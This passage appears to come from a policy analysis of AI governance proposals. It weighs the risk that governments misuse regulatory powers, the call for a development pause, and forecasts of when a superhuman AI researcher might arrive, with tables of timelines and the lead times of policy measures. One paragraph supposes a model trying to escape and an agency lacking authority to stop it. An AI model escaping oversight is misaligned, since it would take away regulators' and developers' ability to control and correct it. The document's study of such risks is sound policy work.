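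An article in The Dispatch raises the concern that private oversight would give lawmakers an excuse to stop following the technology, which would weaken the state further. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports Ball's general vision but thinks it depends on companies developing AI in an open market. If development moved into a secret government project, lawsuits and customers would have much less influence.

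### Whether governments would misuse new powers

Giving officials more power to regulate may tempt them to use it too early. Bullock (2026) admits there is no guarantee against this, but expects companies to benefit too, because a competent government can respond to public alarm with narrower rules. Most of Winter and Bullock's measures give officials knowledge and staff, which they could not easily use to harm a company. Updatable definitions are easier to misuse, because an agency that can redefine "frontier model" can extend the law to companies that legislators meant to leave out.

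Flexible rules also reduce democratic control. Agencies can change a rule faster than a legislature, especially if they skip public consultation, but voters cannot remove the officials who run the agencies. Winter and Bullock would limit what agencies may decide and have elected politicians supervise them. They add that an unprepared government is more likely to take over AI development in a hurry, which would leave the public with even less say.

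A government could also use its new strength to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan, even though losing control of an AI would need a fast response. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers suited to a real emergency to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that testers have shown will refuse illegal orders.

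Without emergency powers, an agency could discover that a model was trying to escape and have no clear authority to stop it. American officials suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026, but they had no clear rules for doing so. A narrow power with an expiry date and quick court review, somewhat like the suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act, would let an agency act with less danger of abuse than a broad emergency law.

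### The case for stricter rules now

Some people think preparation is too weak a response. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls for an industry-wide pause or major slowdown in frontier development, followed by an international agreement. These forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to surpass human AI researchers soon, and think companies are not on track to align it.

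Winter and Bullock oppose a ban on frontier development. They doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would keep developing it, and they see no realistic chance of a ban becoming law soon. They argue that their own measures are more politically realistic in the short term, and that people who want stricter rules should support these measures while continuing to campaign for more.

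The two sides disagree partly about how much time is left. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They wrote in April 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and METR's finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A government that follows their advice still has to decide when to move from preparation to restrictions, and companies can always argue that it is too soon.

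### Whether there is enough time

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would almost certainly be transformative.

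They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to cases that match METR's current estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up for each gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
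| Extending the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in staff productivity that AI companies report | Mid-2028 |

The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods rely on METR's report or on figures from AI companies. The forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Earlier predictions had overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by their main measures AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

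A government cannot plan around a date that moves by a year or more within months, but it can compare how long different measures take. These are rough estimates, counted from the decision to start:

| Measure | Likely time | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing and secure channels between agencies | 2 to 6 months | Negotiating with companies |
| More money for an existing testing body | 3 to 12 months | Budget votes |
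| A reserve of outside experts | 6 to 18 months | Security clearances and conflicts of interest |
| Whistleblower protection | 6 months to 2 years | Passing a law, though no agency has to write detailed rules |
| Reporting duties | 1 to 3 years | Passing a law, then building secure systems and hiring people to read the reports |
| Conditional rules and updatable definitions | 2 to 4 years | Passing a law, writing regulations and developing tests for the triggers |
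| Licensed private regulators | 3 to 5 years | Passing a law, setting up a licensing body and waiting for new companies to form |

A government that began in January 2027 could probably have the first two measures working within a year, and perhaps also a small reserve of experts and a whistleblower law. Under the November forecast, a measure that takes until January 2028 has a 35% to 65% chance of coming after AI has overtaken top experts. Conditional rules and licensed regulators would more likely than not be late.

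The slower measures are still worth starting because the forecast could be wrong by several years, and the most dangerous models may appear some time after transformative AI first arrives. Governments can also divide a slow measure into parts. For example, Congress could pass a conditional rule with one trigger that testers can already measure, and let an agency add more triggers later.

The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies held back the most capable models for a year, a reporting law that took 18 months might be in force before those models appeared. But officials would first have to hire skilled testers to judge when to start the delay and whether companies were keeping to it.
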